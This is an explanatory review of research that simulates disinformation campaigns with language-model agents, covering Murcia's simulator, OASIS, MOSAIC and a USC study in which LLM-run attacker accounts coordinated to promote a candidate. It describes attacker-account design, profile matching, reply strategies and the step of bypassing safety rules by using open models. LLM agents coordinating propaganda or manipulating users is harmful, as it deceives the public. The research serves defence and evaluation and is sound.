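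- **Logic rules** control how the simulation runs, for example how many messages it produces and how likely users are to interact.

The language model's instructions include the attributes and the context. The logic rules are part of the surrounding program, which controls when the model is called and how its reply is used.

In a small version of the scenario, Pastor-Galindo and colleagues had GPT-4 play three characters during a wave of false reports about fraud in the previous Sunday's election. The characters were a 25-year-old American extremist who believed the fraud had happened, a 60-year-old European political leader and a sarcastic automated troll from Russia. The only rule was that they took turns to read and post.

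They then asked GPT-4 what two more characters would think before and after reading the thread. A 40-year-old citizen still trusted the result, while an angry teenager began to doubt it. Next, GPT-4 added a fact-check, some context for the troll's post, and ratings of how truthful and emotional each message was. With these additions, both characters remained confident in the result.

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues produced these examples by prompting GPT-4 by hand, and they state that the examples don't come from running the framework. The examples aren't evidence about teenagers or fact-checks. GPT-4 had been told that the teenager was angry, so it is unsurprising that it wrote a wavering teenager. The same model also wrote the false claims, the fact-check and the reactions to both. To learn anything about fact-checking, a researcher would at least have to run the scenario many times with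 and without the fact-check and compare the results with how real people respond.

### The simulated users

In December 2025, the group described a working simulator in *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues, 2025). The program creates a social network, simulates its users and lets an experimenter insert a disinformation campaign. It can also display the artificial posts on Mastodon, an open-source platform similar to X, so that a person can scroll through them. It does not yet include the moderation and other countermeasures described in the proposal.

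The program starts by creating the users. It draws each user's age from the age distribution of people online and picks an occupation that fits the age, so older users tend to be retired. It then gives each user up to five interests and a yes-or-no value for each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, neuroticism, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness).

Each user also has scores from 0 to 100 for influence and activity. The influence scores follow a power law, which gives most users a low score and a few a very high one. The program raises the score for extraverts and lowers it for older people. Finally, a language model writes a life story of 150 to 300 words. One user in the article is George, a retired man of 68 interested in health and history, with an influence score of 28.4.

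The program uses these attributes to assign one of five user types. Lurkers, such as George, mostly read. Sporadic users rarely take part. Socializers like and reply, debaters argue, and advanced users often do a bit of everything.

### Who follows whom

The program then builds the network of followers using three principles. Similar people tend to connect ("homophily"). People also tend to connect with friends of their friends ("triadic closure"). A few links join people who have little in common. In Calder Mills, a retired nurse might follow other pensioners who garden, some of the people they follow, and a nephew studying in another city.

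These links determine how far a story can spread. If every user has ten followers and none of them overlap, a post that everyone shares can reach 10 people, then 100 more, then 1,000 more. In a close-knit group, users have many of the same followers. If only half of each user's followers are new to the story after the first step, the post reaches 10 people, then 50 more, then 250 more. A link to someone very different makes up for some of that loss by bringing in a new group of people.

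Independent research supports building a network this way. In *Homophily as a process generating social networks*, Talaga and Nowak (2019) found that similarity, especially combined with some random rewiring of links, is enough to reproduce many typical features of real social networks, including tight clusters and short paths between distant people.

Once the network exists, the most active users publish some opening posts so that nobody starts with an empty feed. The program then gives each user a turn in a fixed order. On each turn, the user's feed shows posts, comments and shares from the accounts they follow. The simulator has no recommendation system, so users see a stranger's post only if someone they follow shares or comments on it. On most large platforms, an algorithm also shows people popular posts by strangers, and a false story can spread widely that way even if its author has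 no followers.

### How a user picks the next action

On each turn a user can read, post, comment, share, like, follow or unfollow. The program chooses among these with a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. For every pair of actions i and j there is a number

p_ij = Pr(next action is j | current action is i)

and the numbers for each current action add up to 1. The actual values are in the article's supplementary material. The table below uses invented ones and only three actions.

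| User and last action | Read next | Reply next | Post next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater, read | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Debater, replied | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Debater, posted | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lurker, read | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Lurker, replied | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lurker, posted | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose a debater has just read something. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. The debater reads again if the number is below 0.60, replies if it is from 0.60 to 0.90, and posts if it is above 0.90. If the number is 0.72, the debater replies, and the program uses the "replied" row for the next turn. Over a long run, this debater would spend about 59 per cent of turns reading, 31 per cent replying and 10 per cent posting. The lurker would spend 96 per cent reading, 3 per cent replying and 1 per cent posting.

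Buitrago López and colleagues based the real tables on large studies of Twitter. One of these found that shares made up more than half of what users produced, so the tables give sharing a high probability. The program then adjusts the table for each debater. Extraversion, for instance, makes posting and replying more likely. The program also adds a little random noise so that no two debaters are identical, then rescales each row so that it adds up to 1. If an extraverted debater's chance of posting after reading rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the row adds up to 1.02, and dividing each entry by that total gives 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118.

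Buitrago López and colleagues give sporadic users the same table as lurkers because they think the two groups differ only in how often they are active. They leave that difference to the scheduler, which is puzzling because the scheduler they describe gives everyone equal turns.

The article also calls the users' decisions "deterministic", although they are random draws. The table is fixed, and anyone can inspect it. A researcher who starts the random number generator from the same value (the "seed") should get the same sequence of actions.

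The drawback of this clarity is that the content of a post has no effect on what a user does next. A debater who has just read that the clinic is closing is exactly as likely to reply as one who has just read about a lost cat. The simulator therefore can't show that a more convincing lie gets more shares. A user who comes to believe the clinic story may write about it differently but won't become more likely to share it. Wording can still affect measured beliefs, because in their 2026 study Buitrago López and colleagues have a language model answer questions as each user, based on the user's profile and the posts that user has read.

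### Memory and writing

When the chain selects a post or a reply, the program assembles a prompt from the user's profile and life story, relevant memories, and the task, which includes the topic, the language and a maximum length. For a reply, it adds the original post. The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes the text, and the program publishes it.

Each user has two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is a list of the most recent actions, with their times and contents. When the list is full, the language model condenses part of it into summaries, which go into long-term memory with a theme and a date. A second, much smaller model turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When the user next writes about a subject, the program looks for the summaries whose vectors are closest to that subject. If the retired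 nurse complained about the forty-minute bus ride in an early post, the program can retrieve that complaint when the clinic comes up again, even if the new post doesn't contain the word "bus".

The experimenter sets the topic for the whole simulation, and users write their opinions about it. This saves time but favours the attacker. In a real neighbourhood group, the consultant's false story about the clinic has to compete for attention with posts about lost cats, parking and football results. If everyone in the simulated town is already discussing health care, the consultant doesn't have to get their attention first.

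### How attacker accounts work

The experimenter runs a campaign through a separate part of the program called the "red module", which follows the plan, prepare and execute phases of DISARM. The articles call the attacker accounts "red agents". In 2025, Buitrago López and colleagues described two types of campaign, one that releases a new story and one that amplifies a story already circulating.

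In the planning stage, the experimenter selects a simulated network and chooses a target by filtering its users by attributes such as age, education or interests. For Calder Mills, the target might be everyone over 60 interested in health. Each attacker account also receives an objective, such as dividing the audience or distorting the facts.

In the preparation stage, the experimenter writes the false story or has a model write it, and decides how many attacker accounts to create. The program gives these accounts profiles that closely match those of the targeted users, so that they form links with them more easily. When an attacker account writes something, the instructions to the model specify who the account pretends to be, whom it addresses, what the message should achieve, and what the post should be about.

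In the execute stage, the attacker accounts join the ordinary users on the network. The experimenter can set how often these accounts post, whether they flood the network, and when they reply. The accounts can also favour posts that fit their story, or boost one another for a while to look popular.

Profile matching gives new attacker accounts connections that real operators struggle to get, so a simulated campaign may reach more people than a real one with the same number of accounts.

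The simulated attackers' writing may be weaker than in real life because Buitrago López and colleagues kept their prompts within Gemini's safety rules. A real operator could use an open model without such rules.

The 2026 study extends the module to three types of campaign. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025), which the study draws on for these types, analysed 80 real incidents and identified seven strategies. One type of campaign releases a prepared story, as before. In the other two, the program first collects a sample of ordinary posts, and the language model identifies the dominant story in them. The model then judges how closely each new message fits that story. When the fit is close enough, the attacker accounts either support the message with posts, replies, likes and shares, or reply to it with a competing story.

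In these two types, the language model therefore writes text and also evaluates posts to determine whether an attacker reacts. The ordinary users still act without regard to content. This gives the simulated attackers an advantage that real attackers don't have, because real residents can also pick out the messages they care about and argue back.

### Letting the model decide

Yang and colleagues took a different approach with OASIS, a simulator that can imitate X or Reddit with up to a million users. When a user becomes active, the language model receives some posts along with the user's profile and memory. It chooses from up to 21 actions, including muting someone and doing nothing, and writes down its reasoning. A simulated resident who reads the clinic story could scroll past because it seems doubtful or share it because it seems alarming.

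Fixed rules still control much of OASIS. Each user has 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day, and a recommendation system decides which posts the user sees. The version for X combines popular posts from accounts the user follows with posts by strangers that match the user's interests. The version for Reddit ranks posts by a "hot score" based on Reddit's published formula:

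h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of votes for and against, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. For a post with more votes for than against, multiplying the net votes by ten adds 1 to the score, as does posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. The Murcia simulator has nothing comparable, so a researcher testing whether a few early votes from fake accounts could push the clinic story to the top of a forum would need something like OASIS.

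Using the language model to choose users' actions takes much more computation than using probabilities. In a network of 800 lurkers and 200 debaters with the invented probabilities above, 100 turns per user produce 100,000 actions, but only about 11,600 are posts or replies that the model has to write. If the model also chose every action, it would have to run 100,000 times. The Murcia group ran networks of up to 100,000 users for 90 minutes on a server with ten processor cores, while Google's computers generated the text. OASIS's largest experiment, with a million ordinary users, took up to a week on 24 powerful graphics processors.

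Most of the million simulated users did very little. The experiment had 60 time steps, each representing three minutes, and an ordinary user had a 1 per cent chance of becoming active in each step. That comes to about 600,000 activations, with roughly 55 per cent of users never active. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes designing such simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of users and how accurately each one behaves.

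Buitrago López and colleagues object to model-driven simulators mainly because these simulators are hard to control and explain. If a simulated town turns against the mayor, a researcher using the Murcia simulator can trace every share to a probability in a table. A researcher using OASIS can read the model's written reasoning for a choice, but that reasoning may not be what produced the choice. Switching to another language model could also change how everyone in the town behaves.

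The rules a researcher writes for a simulation partly determine its results. If the rules give debaters a 30 per cent chance of replying, a finding that debaters reply a lot reflects that setting. Instructions to a language model can have the same effect. *BotVerse* (2026) describes a scenario with 150 disinformation accounts and 350 ordinary users, who are set up to be sceptical of disinformation. Any resistance they showed would come partly from that setting.

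The better design depends on the question. Fixed rules may be enough to compare forty accounts that reply to popular threads with forty that only publish their own posts, since the difference lies mostly in who sees what. Testing whether the bus-ride version of the clinic story spreads further than the Sunday-night version requires users who respond to what they read. Some tests of moderation require this too. In *MOSAIC*, which compares three moderation strategies, a language model predicts whether each user will like, share or flag a post, and the flags would mean little if users couldn't tell a suspicious post from an ordinary one.

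Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Simulating conversations on social media with generative agent-based models* (2025) uses a design similar to Murcia's, but its rules also set each user's stance on the topic before the model writes anything. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes systems that use a language model for a small number of important users and simple rules for everyone else. This makes sense if a few popular accounts spread most of the content, but it would miss a rumour that spreads mainly among people with few followers. AgentTorch, one of the simulators that Yang and colleagues compare with their own, queries a model once for each type of person, such as an age group, and applies the answer to everyone of that type. This allows it to simulate 8.4 million people, but makes everyone within a type much more alike.

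Researchers can also either script the attackers or let language models run them. The Murcia attackers follow a script, so an experimenter can repeat an attack exactly or change one part of it. *IO Factory* (2026) also lets researchers design and vary the campaign, and it records what reached users' feeds and where it came from. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, instead let language models run the attacker accounts and studied how they coordinated. In the simplest condition, the accounts only shared a goal. In others, they also knew who their teammates were or made decisions together. Using language models is better suited to studying the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, because scripted attackers can only use tactics that someone has already thought of.

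## What simulated campaigns have found

In their 2026 study, Buitrago López and colleagues ran the Murcia group's scripted attackers on networks of 1,000 simulated users. Attackers held 0, 4, 6, 8, 15, 30 or 45 per cent of the accounts. The researchers tried three strategies at each share and ran every combination five times, for a total of 105 runs.

Even the smallest of these campaigns would be very large for Calder Mills. The consultant's forty accounts equal 0.13 per cent of the town's 30,000 voters, whereas a 4 per cent share would take about 1,200 accounts. The researchers describe the higher shares as stress tests.

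### Three strategies on three topics

| Strategy | Topic | Reach | Agreement with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a new story | Immigration | Low and variable with few attackers, above 80% at a 30% share, nearly everyone at 45% | Fell without attackers; a few attackers slowed the fall, and many raised agreement |
| Support the dominant story | China, Europe and the United States | High | Changed little beyond what happened without attackers |
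| Reply against the dominant story | Russia–Ukraine war | Above 90% in four of five runs at a 4% share, nearly everyone from 15% | Rose without attackers; fell at every attacker share |

Replying did best overall. Supporting a story ranks first for reach in the article's abstract, but replying ranks first on both measures in its closing comparison, so the two were probably close. The result also fits what real campaigns do, since Orlando and colleagues list coordinated replies to influential accounts among the tactics researchers have documented on real platforms. In Calder Mills, replying would mean answering popular posts about the clinic instead of starting new threads.

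But each strategy was tested on a different topic, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the strategy. Simulated users may be easier to persuade about the war than about immigration, or the language model that generates their responses may produce more fixed opinions on one than the other. Supporting a story that most users already accept also leaves less room to change their opinions. Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their conclusions to the scenarios they tested. Testing every strategy on every topic would take 315 runs.

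The strategies may also differ in how many messages attackers send. Attackers releasing a story wait their turn like everyone else, while the other two kinds react whenever a suitable message appears. If those two kinds write more as a result, replying could seem more effective simply because there were more replies. A fairer test would give each strategy the same number of messages.

### How much reach comes from the network

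Reach here is the share of ordinary users who read at least one message from an attacker. Some of it would occur whatever the attackers wrote. Suppose that each user follows k accounts, that attackers make up a fraction p of all accounts and sit at random places in the network, and that users read something from everyone they follow. The chance that a user follows no attackers is about (1 − p)^k, so

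reach = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten followed accounts, this gives:

| Attackers' share of accounts | Expected reach |
|---|---|
| 4% | 34% |
| 6% | 46% |
| 8% | 57% |
| 15% | 80% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 45% | 99.7% |

The formula does not take into account the story or how well the posts are written. The follower network alone would therefore produce roughly the pattern found for releasing a new story, with low reach at first and nearly everyone reached at 45 per cent. At the consultant's 0.13 per cent, the formula gives a reach of 1.3 per cent.

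The reach of replying is harder to explain by random placement alone. Each user would have to follow about 56 accounts for random placement to give 90 per cent reach at a 4 per cent share. In that case, releasing a story should also have reached nearly everyone at that share, but it didn't. So replying in busy threads, or the extra volume that may come with it, did increase reach.

Running the same accounts with harmless messages and subtracting their reach would show how much of a simulated campaign's reach comes from the content of its messages. *IO Factory* is designed for comparisons of this kind, with a baseline that includes active accounts. Someone who read one message would still count the same towards reach as someone who read fifty. To estimate reach among real people, researchers would need a platform's records of what users saw, since its recommendation system and moderators would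 change the result.

### What the belief score can miss

To measure belief, Buitrago López and colleagues had the language model answer five questions about the story as each user. Two questions used a five-point scale from false to true, and three had two possible answers. The model answered before the user had seen any of the campaign and again after 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the simulation, each time using the user's profile and the posts that user had read so far. The researchers converted the five answers into five numbers between 0 and 1.

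The researchers then scaled each set of five to add up to 1 and compared the sets using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P is the scaled set before the campaign, Q is the set afterwards and each mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, if P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.75, 0.25), the averages are 0.625 and 0.375, the two sums are 0.047 and 0.051, and the divergence is 0.049.

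Swapping P and Q gives 0.049 again, because the measure doesn't record the direction of a change. A campaign that convinced a user would get the same score as one that put the same user off by a mirror-image amount.

The scaling causes a worse problem. Suppose a user's agreement with the clinic story doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, and every answer reflects this. The score depends on how the researchers worded the questions:

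| Wording | Answers before | Answers after | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five items score agreement | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 |
| The last two score disagreement | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.11 |

In the first row, scaling turns both sets into five values of 0.2, which hides a large change of mind. Jensen–Shannon divergence suits probabilities of mutually exclusive options, such as which of five candidates someone will vote for, but not five answers to much the same question.

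The score also counts any change in agreement as an effect. Agreement with the immigration story fell even when nobody pushed it. A simulation with no campaign could therefore score higher than one whose campaign kept agreement at its starting level, which would score 0.

The findings on belief in the table of strategies rest on plots of average agreement, which avoid these faults. A good summary score would reverse any items that score disagreement, then subtract the change in average agreement in runs without attackers from the change in runs with them. The two groups would still differ, because the researchers assessed belief only among users the campaign had reached, and the baseline had no campaign, so it must cover a different group. Users who read a lot may also change their views more in any case. Following the same simulated users through runs with and without attackers would solve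 this.

The answers also may not measure anything like belief. Without attackers, agreement rose for a story that was already dominant and fell for one that ordinary users weren't promoting, as one would expect if the model mostly follows the majority of the posts in its prompt. A resident of Calder Mills might skim those posts, forget most of them or distrust the people who wrote them. Researchers could test how well the model stands in for residents by showing real people the same feeds, asking them the same questions and comparing the shifts in agreement.

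*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) raises another problem, that a model instructed to push one position may argue for a different one. Researchers should therefore check what the attackers' messages argue before crediting those messages with a change in opinion.

### When language models run the attackers

Orlando and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and partner universities, simulated a campaign in which ten unscripted attackers had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag to forty ordinary users, half of them sympathetic and half opposed. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote the posts and chose the actions. The study used the simulator from *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (Ferraro, Galli and colleagues, 2024), and modelled the ordinary users on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election.

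In the first condition, the attackers knew only their goal. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they had the list and held a private planning session every five rounds, where each attacker reviewed the results and made three recommendations. A separate model then picked the five most popular recommendations and sent them to everyone. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 50 rounds per run.

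| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Planning sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' shares that were of teammates' posts | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Attackers' comments that were on teammates' posts | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| Possible links between attackers that formed | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Similarity of attackers' posts (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in which posts attackers shared (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
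| All users' original posts that carried the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

On several measures, naming the teammates worked almost as well as planning. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, calls this the most striking finding. The first column may be more surprising, because it shows that most of this coordination needed only a common goal. Attackers who didn't know who their teammates were still gave them 83 per cent of their shares, presumably since their posts promoted the same candidate. Sharing at random would have given teammates about 18 per cent, as each attacker had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts.

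With ten attackers, only 90 links are possible, and both of the more organised groups formed nearly all of them, so planning could add little. The researchers also ran a larger version with 500 users, 100 of them attackers, for 300 rounds. Each user had a 4 per cent chance of acting in a round, or about 12 actions over the whole run. The attackers formed 2.8 per cent of the possible links with only a goal, 4.4 per cent with named teammates and 4.8 per cent with planning. Naming teammates therefore still gave most of the gain, even though most of the possible links remained unformed. Planning had a larger effect than naming teammates on how much attackers shared the same posts. The overlap was 0.28 with only a goal, 0.32 with named teammates and 0.40 with planning. The published results for the larger version don't show how much these figures would vary between runs.

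The experiment does not establish the claim that attackers coordinate once they simply know their teammates, because the instructions that named the teammates also included an order to work as a team. Attackers were told that they "must actively coordinate" with their teammates and that "Coordination is not optional". A fourth condition with the names but no order would show which of the two mattered.

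The evidence on the hashtag is weaker than the evidence on coordination. Orlando and colleagues reported identical hashtag figures for three runs in an October 2025 preprint and for ten runs in the published version, although their figures on links and post similarity changed. The published hashtag figures may therefore still describe three runs. The goal-only figure of 42 per cent had a standard deviation of 19 points, larger than the 12-point gap between it and the planning figure. The percentages also include the attackers' own posts.

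Ordinary users shared the attackers' posts more often when the attackers were better organised. Each post received an average of 0.75 shares from ordinary users in the first condition, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. The mix of users who responded hardly changed, and sympathetic users took up the hashtag sooner than opponents. Coordination seems to have drawn more activity from much the same audience. The study didn't measure belief, and a user can repeat a hashtag to argue with it.

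Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated campaigns of this kind are "already technically possible". The study supports this claim for a setting with no moderators or suspended accounts, where one account in five belonged to the campaign. Smaller models often struggled to produce suitable campaign posts, though the small models of late 2026 are probably better at it.

The researchers suggest that platforms look for accounts that behave alike, and the attackers shared the same posts about three times as consistently as ordinary users. But the ordinary users came from two opposing camps, so the comparison doesn't show whether a detector could tell the attackers from a real group of the candidate's supporters. Orlando and colleagues plan to base future attackers on records of real operations, which would make such a test more realistic. *TeleTwin* similarly calibrates a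 simulation of ordinary conversation to Telegram discussions of a crisis and uses it to test detectors.

### Testing countermeasures

*MOSAIC* compares ways of moderating a small network that starts with 50 users and can gain up to two in each of 40 rounds. One in ten of the news posts is false, taken from a database kept by NewsGuard. The researchers tested four conditions:

- **No fact-checking.** Users react to posts as they like.
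- **Community notes.** Users can add corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections.
- **Outside fact-checker.** A separate language model reviews popular or flagged posts and removes those it considers false with at least 90 per cent confidence.
- **Hybrid.** The network has both, and the fact-checker needs only 70 per cent confidence to remove a post with notes.

The researchers conclude that moderation reduces the spread of misinformation and increases engagement with accurate news. Their counts support the claim about accurate news better than the claim about misinformation. The table below gives the total number of shares, likes and comments on false posts, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets. The rows show which model simulated the users.

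| Simulated users | No fact-checking | Community notes | Outside fact-checker | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

False posts got more engagement with the outside fact-checker than with no fact-checking, whichever model played the users. For two of the three models, they also got a larger share of total engagement. Only community notes lowered that share for every model, and the drop for GPT-4o was tiny.

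The fact-checker's removals can't explain the increase in engagement with accurate news either. When Claude played the users, the outside fact-checker correctly identified none of the false posts, yet engagement with accurate posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508. The researchers suspect that models avoid reacting to posts when they are unsure what is true. If so, a model may react more to everything once its instructions suggest that somebody is checking. The experiment would then mostly measure how models respond to instructions about moderation, rather than the effects of moderation itself. Keeping the users' instructions identical and changing only which posts the fact-checker removes would separate the effect of the removals from that of the instructions. The published table also has only one set of counts per condition, so it's hard to know how much of the increase is due to chance.

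Fact-checking was most accurate with Claude's users under the hybrid scheme, which caught 81 per cent of the false posts without flagging any accurate ones. At the other extreme, an outside fact-checker without web access caught 64 per cent of the false posts that GPT-4o's users saw, but almost four in five of the posts it flagged were accurate. When it could search the web and reviewed ten posts per round instead of five, it caught 90 per cent of the false posts, and the share of flagged posts that were accurate fell to about half.

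False news also spread less than accurate news in every condition, including the one without fact-checking. Studies of people have found that false news spreads faster and further. The researchers think the models' safety training may make them reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. If the models rarely share false news, a moderation scheme has little to prevent. Real residents of Calder Mills might forward the clinic story within seconds, before anyone doubts it.

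The researchers compared their simulated users with real ones. They surveyed 204 people, built a simulated user from each person's answers, and had both groups react to the same 30 posts. The average numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, but the real people shared slightly more. However, two groups can give the same number of likes to different posts. For a test of moderation, the simulated users would need to match people's reactions to each post, especially the false ones, which made up only a tenth of the sample.

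The shape of the network can also matter. In an early study with GPT-3.5, *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried three countermeasures on networks of about 300 users. Blocking influential users and announcing how accurate the news was both helped, but how well they worked depended on the network. This is plausible for blocking, because removing the best-connected person has a large effect where a few people hold most of the links, and a much smaller one where everyone has about twelve.

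Li and colleagues also found that extraverted and open-minded users shared more false news. Earlier research on people found the same, which they take as a sign that the simulation is reliable. But their prompt explained that extraverts are sociable and then asked each user whether to share the news "based on your personality", so the model may only have been following that hint. A tougher check would be to leave out the explanation and see whether the pattern remained.

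In these tests, the misinformation doesn't adapt to the defence. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* criticises simulators such as Murcia's for not treating misinformation and correction as a contest between two sides with limited budgets. A real consultant who saw community notes under the clinic story would reword it, move to another group or start rating the notes.

### Simulated attacks for training

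A simulated attack can be useful for training even if it predicts nothing about real audiences, because the trainers can check the trainees' answers. *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations* (Oliveri, Dey and Gadek, 2025) describes a system in which trainers choose a technique from DISARM and set the number and type of attacker accounts, their active hours, topics and connections, and when the attack starts. The simulated users interact according to probabilities, much as in the Murcia simulator.

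The first example was a fake grassroots campaign, or "astroturfing", against French military spending, involving about 130 of 650 accounts. These accounts used a list of ten keywords and were especially active at night, as researchers have observed in real campaigns. After the attack began, two hashtags that matched the campaign's message trended on a private Mastodon server. This test is more informative than most because Mastodon's own software produced the list of trending topics.

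In the second example, 14 influential accounts, or 2.6 per cent of the network, began to promote the topic of elections. Within nine hours, 68 per cent of ordinary users had interacted with them, and 98.8 per cent did so in the last nine hours of the following day. These figures depend heavily on the simulator's rules. Every interaction increases a user's interest in the topic, which makes the next interaction more likely, whereas real followers can get bored or annoyed.

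As with automated detectors, the bigger danger is that trainees learn patterns specific to the simulator. A town clerk's staff who had practised on accounts that post at night might miss a campaign that posts during office hours, or wrongly accuse a nurse who works night shifts. To test whether the exercise helps, trainers could randomly assign staff to it or to an ordinary briefing, then give both groups an archive that mixes real accounts from a known operation with genuine ones. They would need to count how many of the operation's accounts each group found and how many real people it wrongly accused.

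## Whether simulated users behave like people

Crude simulated users may be good enough for a training exercise. But if the town clerk in Calder Mills wants to know whether a fact-check would stop the clinic story, the simulated residents have to respond to the story and the fact-check roughly as real residents would, and validation means checking whether they do.

### Kinds of validation

No simulation matches the real world in every respect. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses a standard called operational validity, under which a model is valid if its results are accurate enough for its purpose. A simulator could be accurate enough to compare two posting schedules but not to compare two versions of the clinic story.

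External validation uses evidence from outside the simulation, while internal validation uses only the simulation's own behaviour. Either kind can be subjective (based on judgement) or objective (based on measurement). Disinformation research has examples of all four combinations.

| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| External | Li and colleagues noted that their simulated extraverts shared more false news, as in earlier research on people | *MOSAIC* compared people's reactions to posts with those of their simulated counterparts |
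| Internal | A researcher scrolls through the Murcia simulator's posts on Mastodon to see whether users act as designed | Buitrago López and colleagues built each network three times and measured how much its statistics varied |

Larooij and Törnberg regard internal checks as a way to verify that a simulation's program works, but as weak evidence that it represents the real world, because a simulation can be consistent and still be wrong about people.

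### A review of 35 simulations

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched the academic database Scopus and found 209 papers. They added others from reference lists and kept 35 in which several simulated users interacted and the aim was to reproduce human social behaviour. These include OASIS and the simulators by Li and colleagues and by Ferraro and colleagues. One person classified all the papers without a second person checking, though this mostly meant recording which methods each paper used.

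Subjective validation was the main method in 22 of the 35 papers and the only method in 15. Usually this meant that someone found the simulation believable, and in some cases the judge was another language model. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025 preprint) points out that human judges may pass poor text if they have to guess whether AI wrote it and have no real example to compare it with.

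About half the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress. But researchers often compared the wrong thing. Some checked whether simulated posts resembled real posts in style, although their simulations were meant to show how people react to each other.

Most of the papers also reported only one run, so their results could be due to chance. Larooij and Törnberg blame the cost. They calculate that a run with 100 users and 100,000 model calls would have cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and 1,000 runs to test different settings would have cost $5,000. They put the total for the stronger GPT-4.1 at $500,000, but 1,000 runs at their own figure of $100 each would cost $100,000.

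Cost is a weaker excuse now, because the same run costs $6 at GPT-6 Luna's September 2026 price. The calculation assumes only 100 tokens of input per call, which is too few for a profile and memories, but even with 2,000 tokens a run would cost $25.

### Why language models may make validation harder

Agent-based models were hard to validate long before language models. They contain so many assumptions about behaviour that a modeller can adjust them to fit almost any data. Larooij and Törnberg give three reasons why language models may make this worse.

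Language models' replies vary and are hard to explain. In the Murcia simulator, these problems affect simulated users' posts and their answers about their beliefs, but not their choice of actions.

Language models also misrepresent the people they play. They tend to write more politely and at greater length than people do, and they exaggerate stereotypes. Because their training data includes social science, a simulation may reproduce a known finding only because the model was trained on it, which Larooij and Törnberg call "data leakage". For example, a model playing an extravert may share false news because published studies report that extraverts do. Researchers could reduce this risk by testing simulated users against unpublished results.

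A language model also cannot internally check whether its output is correct, and the output can become erratic in situations unlike those in its training data. This is a particular problem for disinformation research because campaigns can invent unprecedented stories.

### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. According to Buitrago López and colleagues, they discuss its limitations and propose best practices for using models as stand-ins for people. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, starts from the worry that social scientists will over-interpret noise from models that even computer scientists don't fully understand, but argues that predicting human behaviour is valuable enough to justify looking for a rigorous method. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require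 a Boundary* (2025) lists concerns about bias, validation and lack of variety, but leaves the method's value an open question.

Real-world experiments and older simulations have serious limits too, but the lack of a better method doesn't make a simulation more accurate.

Weaker validation may be enough when a wrong answer would do little harm. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using these simulations to try out ideas quickly, generate artificial data and develop early theories, and they built one themselves in 2025 to test ways of improving social media. For example, attackers in a simulation might do better by replying in busy threads than by starting new ones, and a platform could then look for that pattern in its own records. If the simulation is wrong, the platform has wasted some analysts' time. The town clerk would risk much more by relying on a simulation alone to choose a response to the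 clinic story.

### The Murcia simulator's own checks

Buitrago López and colleagues tested their simulator's networks, its users' actions and the posts they wrote. The table shows the averages for three network sizes. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. The average distance between users, in steps, is the inverse of the closeness the researchers reported. The last column gives the approximate distance if the same number of links joined users at random, calculated as ln N / ln k for N users with k links each.

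| Users | Links per user | Density | Steps between users | Steps in a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.96 | 1.0% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 11.64 | 0.12% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 13.30 | 0.013% | 9.0 | 4.4 |

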